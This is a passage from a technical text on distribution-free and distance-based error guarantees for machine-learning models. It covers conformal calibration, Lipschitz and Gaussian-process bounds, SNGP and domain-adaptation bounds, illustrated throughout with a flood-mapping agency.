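All these guarantees are averages over cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's prediction intervals might contain the true drop for 95% of all patients but for no patient under 25.

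The agency might ask for a stronger guarantee that, whatever the population, the selector will accept an image with a probability of at most 5% if the model fails more than 5% of the time on images like it. A version of the two-worlds argument shows why no useful selector can provide this guarantee.

In the first world, the flood model is perfect. In the second, it always fails in a region around one image that contains a billionth of all images, and is perfect everywhere else. A calibration set of 1,000 images has at most a one-in-a-million chance of including an image from that region. The selector therefore almost always gets the same data in both worlds, and accepts the image with almost the same probability. The promise limits this probability to 5% in the second world, so it cannot be noticeably higher in the first. The same reasoning applies to every other image, so the selector would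 send about 95% of a perfect model's maps to the analyst.

Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) established the corresponding result for prediction intervals, as did Lei and Wasserman in work that began with *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). As Barber and colleagues restate it, a method that guarantees 95% coverage at almost every input, for every distribution, must produce intervals of infinite average length wherever single inputs have zero probability. The doctor would have to tell patients that their blood pressure could change by any amount. The theorem assumes nothing about how the truth varies between similar inputs, and assuming that it varies smoothly can avoid this result.

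Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, that the error rate be at most 5% in every possible group containing at least 10% of cases. A crude way to meet it is to keep the overall error rate at or below 0.5%, because then no group of that size can have a rate above 5%, even if it contains all the errors. They prove that no method can do much better. With this approach, the agency would need 598 accepted maps without a failure, instead of 59.

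### Guarantees for named groups

The agency can do better if it defines the groups in advance. It might calibrate separately for deserts, deltas and cities, giving each landscape its own threshold and limit. Statisticians call this group-conditional validity, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists it among the ways to bypass part of the impossibility result.

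Guaranteeing a limit for each landscape separately requires more data. To show with 95% confidence that selective risk is below 5% in one landscape, the agency needs at least 59 accepted maps without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that all ten limits hold together for ten landscapes, it needs 104 in each, or 1,040 in total. Barber and colleagues also consider overlapping groups, such as all patients within a certain distance of a given patient, and show that the amount of data needed grows with the complexity of the collection of groups.

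Pham Cong and colleagues found that with a single threshold for all patterns of missing inputs, the harm rate in the worst pattern reached 29% on a dataset of emotional speech, although the overall limit was 20%. With a separate threshold for each pattern, the worst rate fell to 19% or less, and the accuracy gain stayed the same. This worked because the system can always detect which inputs are missing. The agency likewise needs to know an image's group before it has a map, so it can use "images under cloud shadow" as a group only if it can detect the shadows.

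A group limit still applies only to the average over the group. A delta with unusual soil can have a much higher failure rate than the others, and the agency will not notice unless it uses separate calibration data for that delta.

### Many maps of the same flood

Calibration cases are usually exchangeable only if they come from separate events. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, warns that nearby places resemble each other, which violates the assumption behind standard conformal prediction. Suppose the agency has 1,000 calibration images, 20 from each of 50 floods, and the next image comes from a new flood. Swapping the new image with a calibration image would change the joint distribution, because 19 other images come from the calibration image's flood and none come from the new image's flood.

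Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 20 images of each flood have the same score. The agency flags scores above the 50th highest of the 1,000 calibration scores, expecting 5% false alarms. The 50th highest score belongs to the third-highest flood, whose images occupy places 41 to 60. If floods are exchangeable, a new flood scores above the third highest of 50 with probability 3/51, or 5.9%, so even the average false-alarm rate exceeds 5%. The variation between calibration sets is a bigger problem. Under the distribution that Ramos and colleagues give for such clusters, the true false-alarm rate would be above 10% for 11% of calibration sets. With 1,000 independent images, a rate above 10% would almost never occur.

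Real images of a flood are similar without being identical. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves that with many independent groups of size $m$, the variance of the true false-alarm rate is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

Survey statisticians use the correction in brackets for failure rates, but here $\rho$ measures how strongly two images from the same flood tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. With 20 images per flood and $\rho=0.5$, the standard deviation rises from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

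The correlation between the scores themselves can be misleading. Noonan constructs pairs whose scores have zero correlation but whose dependence at the threshold still increases the variance by 44%. The effective sample size also changes with the threshold. In a collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows when the threshold was at the median and about 621 when it was at the 95th percentile. Because the correlation is rarely known precisely, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends using the number of independent groups as the main measure of sample size.

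The agency can restore exchangeability by choosing one image at random from each flood, provided the floods themselves are exchangeable. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) study this kind of subsampling for data such as repeated measurements of patients. They recommend repeating the draw and combining the results when a user needs a coverage guarantee. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) adapt conformal prediction to grouped data by using a hierarchical form of exchangeability.

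The bound on selective risk can also be invalid when several maps come from the same flood. If the 400 accepted maps came from 20 floods and all 8 failures came from one flood, the 3.6% bound would not hold. Counting by flood would give 1 of 20 with a failed accepted map, and the exact upper bound on the share of such floods would be about 22%.

Dependence does not always change the result much. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tests a system that checks whether portraits meet the rules for passport photos, using a dataset with about 14 images per person. A calibration set limited to three images per person gave the same coverage, 0.92, as a random subset of the same size. The agency can run the same comparison on its own floods.

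Calibrating on more floods does not help if the next one is of a kind missing from the calibration set. Zhou and Wang calibrated their fault detector on some types of machine and tested it on others. Their exact bound allowed at most a 10% chance that the failure rate would exceed the limit. Under random splits, it exceeded the limit in at most 2% of trials, but on unseen machine types it did so in 18% to 26% of trials for three of the four scores. Nearly all of these trials involved valves, the type on which the scores worked worst. With one score, the failure rate exceeded the limit in 63% of the trials that had valves in the test set and in none of the others.

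As a precaution, Zhou and Wang computed a threshold for each known group and used the strictest one. In simulations with a 10% limit, this cut the share of trials that exceeded the limit from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The method still has no guarantee for unseen groups. Weighted conformal methods can keep more coverage when only the mix of cases changes, but they also need calibration cases that resemble the new ones.

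## Turning distance into a bound on error

Calibration limits the failure rate over many maps, but a planner who sends out a boat based on one map wants a limit on that map's error. A theorem with a short proof gives such a limit. It relies on an assumption about how quickly the right answer can change between similar inputs, and nobody can verify this assumption from a finite set of images.

### The Lipschitz bound

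Suppose the planners want to know what share of an image is under water. Write $f(z)$ for the true share and $g(z)$ for the model's estimate, both as functions of the embedding $z$. A function has a slope limit, or Lipschitz constant, of $L$ if its values at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Let $L_g$ be the model's slope limit and $L_f$ the truth's, and let $z_i$ be the embedding of a labelled reference image on which the model's error is $e_i$. Going from the estimate to the truth by way of the reference image gives

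$$|g(z)-f(z)|\le|g(z)-g(z_i)|+|g(z_i)-f(z_i)|+|f(z_i)-f(z)|$$

The first and last terms are at most the slope limits times the distance, so

$$|g(z)-f(z)|\le e_i+(L_g+L_f)\,\lVert z-z_i\rVert$$

If the error at the reference image is 0.02, the slope limits are 1.5 and 0.5, and the distance is 0.1, then the error on the new image is at most $0.02+(1.5+0.5)\times0.1=0.22$. So if the model estimates that 40% of the new image is flooded, the true share lies between 18% and 62%.

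The bound quickly becomes useless as distance grows. A constant guess of 50% is never wrong by more than 0.5, and the bound exceeds that at distances above 0.24. At a distance of 0.49 the bound reaches 1, and no two shares can differ by more than that. To keep the bound below 0.1, the agency needs a labelled image within 0.04 of every new one. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* restates an average version of the theorem, in which the expected loss is at most a constant times the average distance to the nearest training example.

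In that 2025 paper, the loss falls as a power of the number of examples, and the exponent shrinks as the data vary in more directions. With ten directions, halving the typical distance takes about 1,024 times as many images.

The theorem also requires the agency to know the model's error at the reference point, which rules out unlabelled pretraining images and cluster centres. The nearest labelled image may not give the tightest bound. An image at distance 0.05 with an error of 0.10 gives a bound of 0.20, while one at distance 0.08 with an error of 0.01 gives 0.17.

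For yes-or-no answers, the slope limit requires a minimum distance between the embeddings of "yes" and "no" cases. If $f$ is 1 for a flooded street and 0 for a dry one, a slope limit of 0.5 means that flooded and dry streets must have embeddings at least 2 apart, which is the greatest distance possible on a sphere of radius one.

### Computing the model's slope

The agency can bound $L_g$ because it has the model's weights. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases the distance between two points. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore a valid slope limit for a network of ReLU layers. If the foundation model's encoder is frozen, the agency needs this calculation only for the layers that turn embeddings into answers.

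The product of the layers' spectral norms can be much too large. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together multiply every vector by 0.2.

*How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) points out that CLIP-style classifiers, which match images with text, have an explicit slope limit. Their class scores are a constant $\alpha$ (about 100 in CLIP) times the inner product of an image embedding and a text embedding. For two classes whose text embeddings are 0.5 apart, the probability of a class can change by up to 12.5 per unit of distance between image embeddings. Even if the classifier has no error on the reference image and the correct answer never changes, the error bound reaches 1 at a distance of 0.08.

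Engineers can limit the slope during training with spectral normalisation, which scales down any weight matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen limit. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, tested this on a small network built to provide error bounds. Removing the normalisation barely changed the network's accuracy but raised the average error bound from 10 to 2,379.

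### Nobody can measure the truth's slope

If two labelled images lie 0.2 apart and differ by 0.1 in flooded share, $L_f$ must be at least 0.5. More pairs can raise this lower limit, but no finite number of pairs can set an upper limit. For example, two images 0.1 apart that both show 20% flooding give an observed slope of zero, yet an image halfway between them could show 70%, which would require a slope of at least 10. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) makes the same division in a theorem about embeddings. It treats the network's slope as controllable through its design, and calls the part that comes from the best possible predictor uncontrollable.

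Ataei and colleagues measured what happens when a developer assumes too small a slope. Their network learned the function $10\cos x$ from noisy data, and they computed its error bounds with all or part of the slope they had estimated:

| Share of the slope used | Average error bound | Test points outside the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.98 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.32 | 6.6% |
| 10% | 0.52 | 44.5% |

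The predictions were almost equally accurate in all three cases, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice the problem. Ataei and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.5% to noise. Their bounds were also very loose. For $\cos x$, learned from 1,000 points, the average bound was 2.07, although always predicting zero gives an error of at most 1.

Another test left the middle of a curve out of the training data, including the top of a bump 10 units high. The bound contained the whole bump in all five versions of the curve. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the training data still included part of the bump's sides. On the simplest curve, the steepest slope was about 2.4 in the training data and about 3.0 in the gap. If a narrower bump had fitted entirely inside the gap, the training data would have been flat and the slope estimated from them close to zero.

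### When two inputs share an embedding

The bound assumes that the right answer is a function of the embedding. Suppose feature collapse gives a muddy river and a mudflow the same embedding, but the flooded share is 0.1 in one image and 0.9 in the other. No slope limit can hold, because the answers differ at a distance of zero. The model also has to give both images the same estimate, so it must be wrong by at least 0.4 on one of them. In general, if two inputs with the same embedding need answers $a$ and $b$, then

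$$\max\big(|g-a|,|g-b|\big)\ge\frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

Near-collisions cause almost as much error as exact collisions. If the two embeddings are 0.01 apart and the model's slope limit is 1.5, its estimates differ by at most 0.015, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.39 or more. The agency can search its labelled images for such pairs. Finding one proves that the slope limit is large, but if the search finds none, there may still be such pairs among images the agency has not collected.

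Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, apply a bound of this kind to frozen foundation models. They take embeddings of proteins from pretrained models and predict how a cell responds when researchers alter the activity of the gene for that protein. Their theorem covers the simplest predictor, which copies the measured response of the nearest training gene. If $\delta$ is the distance to that gene, $L$ the slope limit of the true responses and $v$ the variance of the measurement noise, then

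$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\text{prediction}-\text{truth}\rVert^2\le L^2\delta^2+v$$

They also prove that a better predictor cannot remove the first term. Suppose every training response is zero. The true response could rise from zero at slope $L$ as the distance from the training genes grows, or fall at the same rate. Both possibilities fit the training data perfectly, but at distance $\delta$ they differ by $2L\delta$, so any prediction is wrong by at least $L\delta$ in one of them.

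In the flood example, copying the true share from the reference image would have an error bound of $0.5\times0.1=0.05$, compared with 0.22 for the model. But a low bound does not make a predictor good. In one of the cell lines that Huang and colleagues tested, copying the nearest gene's response did worse on average than predicting the same mean response for every gene. A more flexible method did better than predicting the mean, but the theorem does not cover it. Huang and colleagues also do not estimate $L$, so their theorem gives no numerical bound for any particular gene.

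Ataei and colleagues came closer to numerical bounds for images. They used features from ResNet-18, a pretrained image network, to compute bounds for a model that draws a box around a face. Some true boxes fell outside the bounds, partly because the slope they had estimated from the data was too small.

### Robots that stay near their training data

A distance-based bound is more practical when researchers can collect data wherever they need it. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses one to plan the movements of simulated robots. A neural network predicts the robot's next state from its current state and command, and the planner avoids situations where the prediction could be too far off.

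The bound uses the slope limit of the error, $f-g$, instead of the sum of the slope limits of the truth and the model. The error's slope limit can be much smaller than that sum. For example, a model that is too high by the same amount everywhere has an error slope of zero, however steep the truth is.

Their trusted region consists of all points within a radius $r$ of selected training points. If $L$ is the error's slope limit and $e$ the largest error at those training points, the error anywhere in the region is at most

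$$\epsilon=Lr+e$$

The robot may end up $\epsilon$ away from where the model expects it, so the plan must stay at least that far from the edge of the region. With $L=0.2$, $e=0.1$ and $r=0.2$, the error bound is 0.14, so each step of the plan must lie within $0.2-0.14=0.06$ of a training point. $L$ must be below 1, because otherwise a larger radius raises the error bound at least as fast as it enlarges the region, and no safe interior remains.

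To estimate the slope, Knuth and colleagues draw many batches of random pairs of points and record the steepest slope in each batch. They fit a distribution with an upper endpoint to these values, check the fit with a statistical test, and use the top of a confidence interval for that endpoint as the slope limit. The full method needs three such limits, and all three hold with a probability of about 93% if each has 97.5% confidence and the samples are independent. This figure holds only as the batches become infinitely large, and the fit can miss a steep but tiny region that no batch sampled.

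In simulation, a flying robot that followed these plans strayed from them by at most about 0.01, well inside the bound of 0.134. With a planner that ignored the trusted region, the largest deviation on each flight averaged 10.6. The researchers had nine million training points and a million more for estimating the slope. The flood agency cannot collect a million flood images on demand, and it cannot choose where its new images come from.

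### Gaussian-process bounds

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing data, the user chooses a kernel, which states how strongly the function's values at two points go together, usually less as the points move apart. The data then turn this into a best estimate $\mu(z)$ and a posterior standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, which measures how uncertain the function's value still is at $z$. A typical error bound has the form

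$$|f(z)-\mu(z)|\le\beta\,\sigma(z)\quad\text{for all }z\text{ in a region}$$

and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) calls this a probabilistic uniform error bound. The factor $\beta$ depends on the region, the data and assumptions about $f$.

The standard deviation plays the part of distance. With a common kernel, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a single noise-free reference point at distance $d$, it is

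$$\sigma=\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}$$

The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function is assumed to change. With $\ell=1$, the standard deviation is about 0.10 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.80 at a distance of 1, and it levels off at 1. With $\ell=10$, the standard deviation at a distance of 1 is only 0.10. Choosing too long a length scale therefore has the same effect as assuming too small a slope for the true function.

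For a fixed kernel, the standard deviation depends on where the reference points lie, not on the answers observed there. Even very unexpected answers do not widen the bound unless the user also changes the kernel.

Some proofs assume that the true function belongs to a space of smooth functions built from the kernel and has a limited size in that space. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) objects that this assumption is hard to interpret and that users generally have to set its constants by rules of thumb. It instead assumes that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process and has a bounded slope. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) adds that a critical assumption, that hyperparameters such as the length scale are accurate, seldom holds in practice.

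Ataei and colleagues tested three standard deviations as an error bound on $\cos x$ with 1,000 training points. The bound averaged only 0.02, a hundredth of the average for their own network, but the true value fell outside the bound at 36% of test points.

### Distance awareness and SNGP

Gaussian processes are slow on large datasets and need good features. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) combined a Gaussian process with a neural network in a method called spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). They call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises steadily with the distance between the input and the training data.

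They define that distance as the average squared distance to all the training data, which does not quite capture the idea. If the training data lie at −1 and 1, this average is 1 at the point 0 and 2 at the point 1, so 0, where there is no data, counts as closer to the data than a training point does. The nearest-neighbour distance in Ataei and colleagues' definition avoids this problem.

SNGP replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so that uncertainty depends on distance in the embedding space. The earlier layers, which compute the embedding $h(x)$, should preserve distances between inputs up to constant factors:

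$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The upper limit stops small changes in an image from moving its embedding far. The lower limit prevents feature collapse by requiring different inputs to have different embeddings.

Liu and colleagues aim for both limits with spectral normalisation. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input and output $x+r(x)$. If the slope of $r$ is at most $a<1$, the correction can shrink or stretch a distance by at most the fraction $a$. After $n$ blocks, this gives

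$$L_1=(1-a)^n,\qquad L_2=(1+a)^n$$

With 12 blocks and $a=0.9$, the network could shrink a distance by a factor of a trillion or stretch it by a factor of 2,200. The theorem rules out exact collapse but allows a near-collapse that no selector could detect in practice.

Users also often set the limit too high for the theorem to apply. *probly* (2026), which describes software for measuring uncertainty, uses a spectral-norm limit of 6 for SNGP. A limit above 1 does not guarantee a positive $L_1$, though the trained network may still keep inputs apart.

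In the original tests, SNGP detected OOD images about as well as or better than an ensemble of ten networks, with a fraction of the computation. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks it among the strongest single-model methods. However, *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) found little difference in OOD detection with and without spectral normalisation, which casts doubt on the explanation for SNGP's performance.

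Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether such methods rank errors well when images change gradually. These are their error AUROC values on corrupted everyday images and on simulated driving scenes with changing light and weather:

| Method | Corrupted images | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output probabilities | 0.782 | 0.854 |
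| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| DDU (density of embeddings) | 0.673 | 0.467 |

Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat ordinary output probabilities, but on the driving scenes the two performed almost equally. DDU also uses spectral normalisation but measures uncertainty only by how common an embedding is, and it did worse than chance on the driving scenes. SNGP also takes the model's prediction into account, which may explain its advantage over DDU. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper by SNGP's developers, gives distance from the decision boundary the same importance as distance from the training data.

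SNGP can also lose its distance awareness as the dataset grows. Its approximate Gaussian process has a fixed number of adjustable weights, and enough data determine all of them, so the uncertainty shrinks even where there are no data. In the tests with a hidden bump, the true value lay outside SNGP's three-standard-deviation range at 64% to 79% of the points in the gap.

An engineer cannot normalise the layers of a frozen foundation model's encoder without changing the encoder. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) instead normalises only a small network on top of a pretrained vision transformer. This limits how fast the answers can change, but the method assumes that the transformer keeps different inputs apart. The skin-lesion and satellite examples of collapse show why a developer should test that assumption for each kind of shift.

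### Low confidence is not low error

Distance from the data does not automatically make an ordinary classifier less confident. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks almost always become highly confident there. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and a straight path away from the data eventually stays within one piece. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate. If one score is $2t$ and the other $t$ at distance $t$, the first class has probability

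$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

which is 99.3% at $t=5$ and 99.995% at $t=10$. The theorem concerns inputs that can move away without limit. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, confidence cannot grow without limit on images, because pixel values have a fixed range. The same applies to a classifier whose inputs are embeddings of length one.

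Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built classifiers that provably lose confidence far from the data. They fit one density to ID images and another, with wider Gaussian clouds, to a broad collection of other images. Write $q$ for the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density, $p$ for the original classifier's probability of a class, and $M$ for the number of classes. With equal weight on both densities, the new probability is

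$$\hat p=\frac{q\,p+1/M}{q+1}$$

Far from the training data, the density of the narrower ID clouds falls faster, so $q$ approaches zero and every class gets a probability close to $1/M$. With ten classes and $p=0.99$, the new probability is 0.98 when $q=100$ and 0.11 when $q=0.01$. The theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class has a probability more than slightly above $1/M$. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead rules out arbitrarily high confidence by adding an extra class to the classifier.

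Meinke and Hein point out that their change does not alter the classifier's most probable class, so every wrong answer stays wrong. A selector that flags low confidence would therefore accept a confident mistake on a familiar river, where $q$ is large, as a distance-based selector would. The guarantee limits missed OOD inputs beyond a certain distance, as any plain distance threshold does, but it does not bound the error rate of accepted predictions.

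### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists often map soil or vegetation across whole continents from measurements at a limited number of sites. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed marking an "area of applicability" on such maps, where the model's cross-validation error should hold on average. In cross-validation, the developer repeatedly trains the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

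The method computes a dissimilarity index for each place, which is its distance to the nearest training site, measured in predictors such as rainfall or elevation. Predictors that matter more to the model get more weight. According to *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), a place lies outside the area of applicability if its index is higher than any observed during cross-validation. The software can also count how many training sites lie within the distance limit, because a single similar site is weak support.

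The method is easy to use because the limit comes from the data and needs no theorem or slope assumption. As in the error test, the flood agency should hold out whole floods. Holding out single images would shorten the distance limit as well as lower the measured error, because a single image usually has close neighbours from the same flood.

The error inside the area of applicability can still be much higher than the cross-validation average. Suppose 90 held-out images lie 0.1 from their nearest training image and 5% of their maps fail, while 10 lie at 0.3 and 30% of their maps fail. The average failure rate is 7.5%. A new delta whose images all lie at 0.3 is inside the area, but if failures there follow the same pattern, 30% of its maps will fail. The agency can show this by reporting the cross-validation error separately for each range of distances.

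## Using unlabelled deployment data to extend a guarantee

The limits the agency gets from calibration hold for the population that supplied the labelled maps. The next floods may come from a different population, and it can take months to learn which maps were right. But the images arrive on the first day, and even without labels they contain information that the calibration data lack.

In the example of the dark and bright worlds, ID data alone could not show whether the OOD images had a brightness below 0.05 or above 0.95. But if one deployment image in ten is OOD, about 14.5% of all deployment images have a brightness above 0.95 in the bright world, compared with 4.5% in the dark one, so a few hundred unlabelled images are enough to tell which world is the real one.

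Unlabelled images cannot show whether the right answer for a given image has changed. Wet peat in a new region might look exactly like flood water in the old one. Every bound on error that uses unlabelled data therefore needs some assumption about the right answers.

### Covariate shift and weighted calibration

Covariate shift strictly means that the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each answer for a given input stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends conformal prediction to the new mix under this strong assumption.

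Suppose the agency wants an interval around each estimate of the flooded share that contains the truth for 90% of images. With 999 exchangeable calibration images, it can use the 900th smallest calibration error as the margin on either side. If deltas are rare in the calibration set but common in deployment, errors on deltas should count for more. The weight of an image is the likelihood ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{deployment}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}$$

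and each calibration image $x_i$ gets the following share of the total when the new image is $x$:

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

The margin is now the smallest error for which calibration images with errors no larger than it hold at least 90% of the total weight. This total includes the new image's weight, with its error treated as infinitely large. The interval then contains the true value with a probability of at least 90%, on average over calibration sets and new images. Only relative weights matter, because any common factor cancels.

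The cost is a smaller effective sample. A popular rule of thumb puts it at

$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

If 950 river images each have a weight of 0.1 and 50 delta images each have a weight of 10, the weights add up to 595 and their squares to 5,009.5. The effective sample size is therefore $595^2/5009.5$, or about 71 equally weighted images. With a target miss rate of 10%, the true miss rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points for 1,000 equally weighted images and about 3.5 points for 71.

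The same weights work for conformal risk control. In the earlier table of 1,000 calibration maps, the selector accepted 20 failures at a threshold of 1.5, which gave a bound of 2.1% on the share of maps that are both accepted and wrong. For a new delta image, the weighted bound is 2.0% if all 20 failures were on rivers, but 10.2% if five of them were on deltas.

Weighting cannot help with inputs that never occur in the calibration population, because their weight would be infinite and the theorem does not cover them. Even a finite weight can be too large to give a useful interval. In the example, any new image with a weight above about 66 has more than 10% of the total weight, so its margin is infinite and the interval for its flooded share runs from 0 to 100%. The method can therefore adapt a guarantee to a new mix of rivers and deltas, but not to volcanic mudflows if the calibration population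 has none.

In practice the agency has to estimate the weights. It can train a classifier to tell deployment images from calibration images, which requires no flood labels. If the classifier gives an image a probability $\hat p$ of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on measurements of aircraft-wing noise, with a target of 90% and an artificial shift:

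| Calibration | Share of intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|
| Unweighted, no shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted, after the shift | 82.2% |
| True weights, after the shift | 90.8% |
| Estimated weights, after the shift | 91.0% |

That 2019 test had only five input variables, and one of the two classifiers had exactly the right form for the shift. The weights are much harder to estimate for an embedding of 512 numbers. A flexible classifier can separate two image collections almost perfectly, and changing its probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the weight from 99 to 999. Even with five variables, the other classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, so the researchers had to cap its outputs at 0.99.

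Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way around this when a simple variable drives the shift. If only the shares of rivers, deltas and cities have changed, the agency can use each landscape's share in deployment divided by its share in calibration as the weight. The agency would also have to defend the assumption that images within each landscape follow the same distribution as before.

### When the change is unknown

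Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do not assume covariate shift or any other particular kind of change. Their theorem bounds how much coverage a user can lose, where coverage here means the share of intervals that contain the truth. The user fixes a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for example by giving less weight to older cases. Let $Z$ be the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ the same sequence after swapping the new case with case $i$. Then

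$$\text{lost coverage}\le\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i}$$

The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, swapping does not change the distribution, so the loss is zero. If the cases are independent, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case.

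Suppose the agency has 500 old maps, whose distribution is 0.2 away from that of the next map, and 500 recent ones, whose distribution is 0.02 away. If it weights them all equally, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 22 percentage points, so a 90% interval might contain the truth only 68% of the time. If it gives the old maps a weight of zero, the possible drop shrinks to 4 points, but it has only half as many maps for calibration. If it gives every map a weight of zero, coverage cannot drop, but every interval is infinite.

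The theorem also holds if the distances compare only the model's errors instead of the full data. If a new sensor changes every image but the errors keep the same distribution, no coverage is lost. This helps explain why calibration often holds under benign shifts.

The method is weaker as a numerical guarantee because the agency cannot calculate the distances. If a classifier can tell old images from new ones 60% of the time, given equal numbers of each, the distance between them is at least 0.2. But the distance may still be large if a classifier fails to separate them, and the agency cannot tell from the images whether the answers have changed. Barber and colleagues therefore recommend the method for users who already have some idea of how their data might drift.

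### The domain-adaptation bound

Researchers in domain adaptation study how a model that learned from one population performs on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analysed the problem in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a standard later form of the bound. For a model $h$ and a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate models,

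$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(h)\le\mathrm{err}_{\text{old}}(h)+\mathrm{disc}+\lambda$$

The discrepancy is the largest increase, over all candidates $f$, in how often $h$ and $f$ disagree:

$$\mathrm{disc}=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[P_{\text{new}}(h\ne f)-P_{\text{old}}(h\ne f)\big]$$

The last term is the joint error of the best single model:

$$\lambda=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[\mathrm{err}_{\text{old}}(f)+\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(f)\big]$$

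To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be that best single model. On new data, $h$ can be wrong only where it disagrees with $f^*$ or where $f^*$ is wrong. The two models disagree on new data at most $\mathrm{disc}$ more often than on old data, and on old data they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding $\mathrm{disc}$ to these error rates gives the three terms of the bound.

For example, if a flood classifier has an error of 3% on old data, the discrepancy is 7 percentage points and $\lambda$ is 1%, then its error on new data is at most 11%. The agency can measure the old error with old labels and can in principle estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled images, but it needs new labels to estimate $\lambda$. Suppose a third of the images in both regions show dark, smooth ground, which is always water in the old region and always peat in the new one. If the images otherwise look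 the same, the discrepancy is zero. But every model gets the dark images wrong in one region or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 33%. A developer who left out $\lambda$ would promise an error of at most 3% when the true error was more than ten times as high.

Developers can also increase the joint error $\lambda$ without noticing. One common approach is to reweight the old data to reduce the discrepancy, but Stavropoulos warns that this can increase $\lambda$ by any amount.

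Stavropoulos improves the rest of the bound with a quantity called the shift multiaccuracy error:

$$\mathrm{SMAE}=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[P_{\text{new}}(h\ne f)-\mathrm{err}_{\text{old}}(f)\big]$$

The shift multiaccuracy error (SMAE) uses no new labels, and the error on the deployment data is at most $\mathrm{SMAE}+\lambda$. The benefit is clearest when nothing has shifted. In that case, if the best candidate has an error of 5%, $\lambda$ is 10%, and the usual bound for an equally good model is 15%. A model trained to have almost no SMAE gets a bound of about 10%. The bound still includes $\lambda$, which cannot be observed.

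### Learners that may refuse

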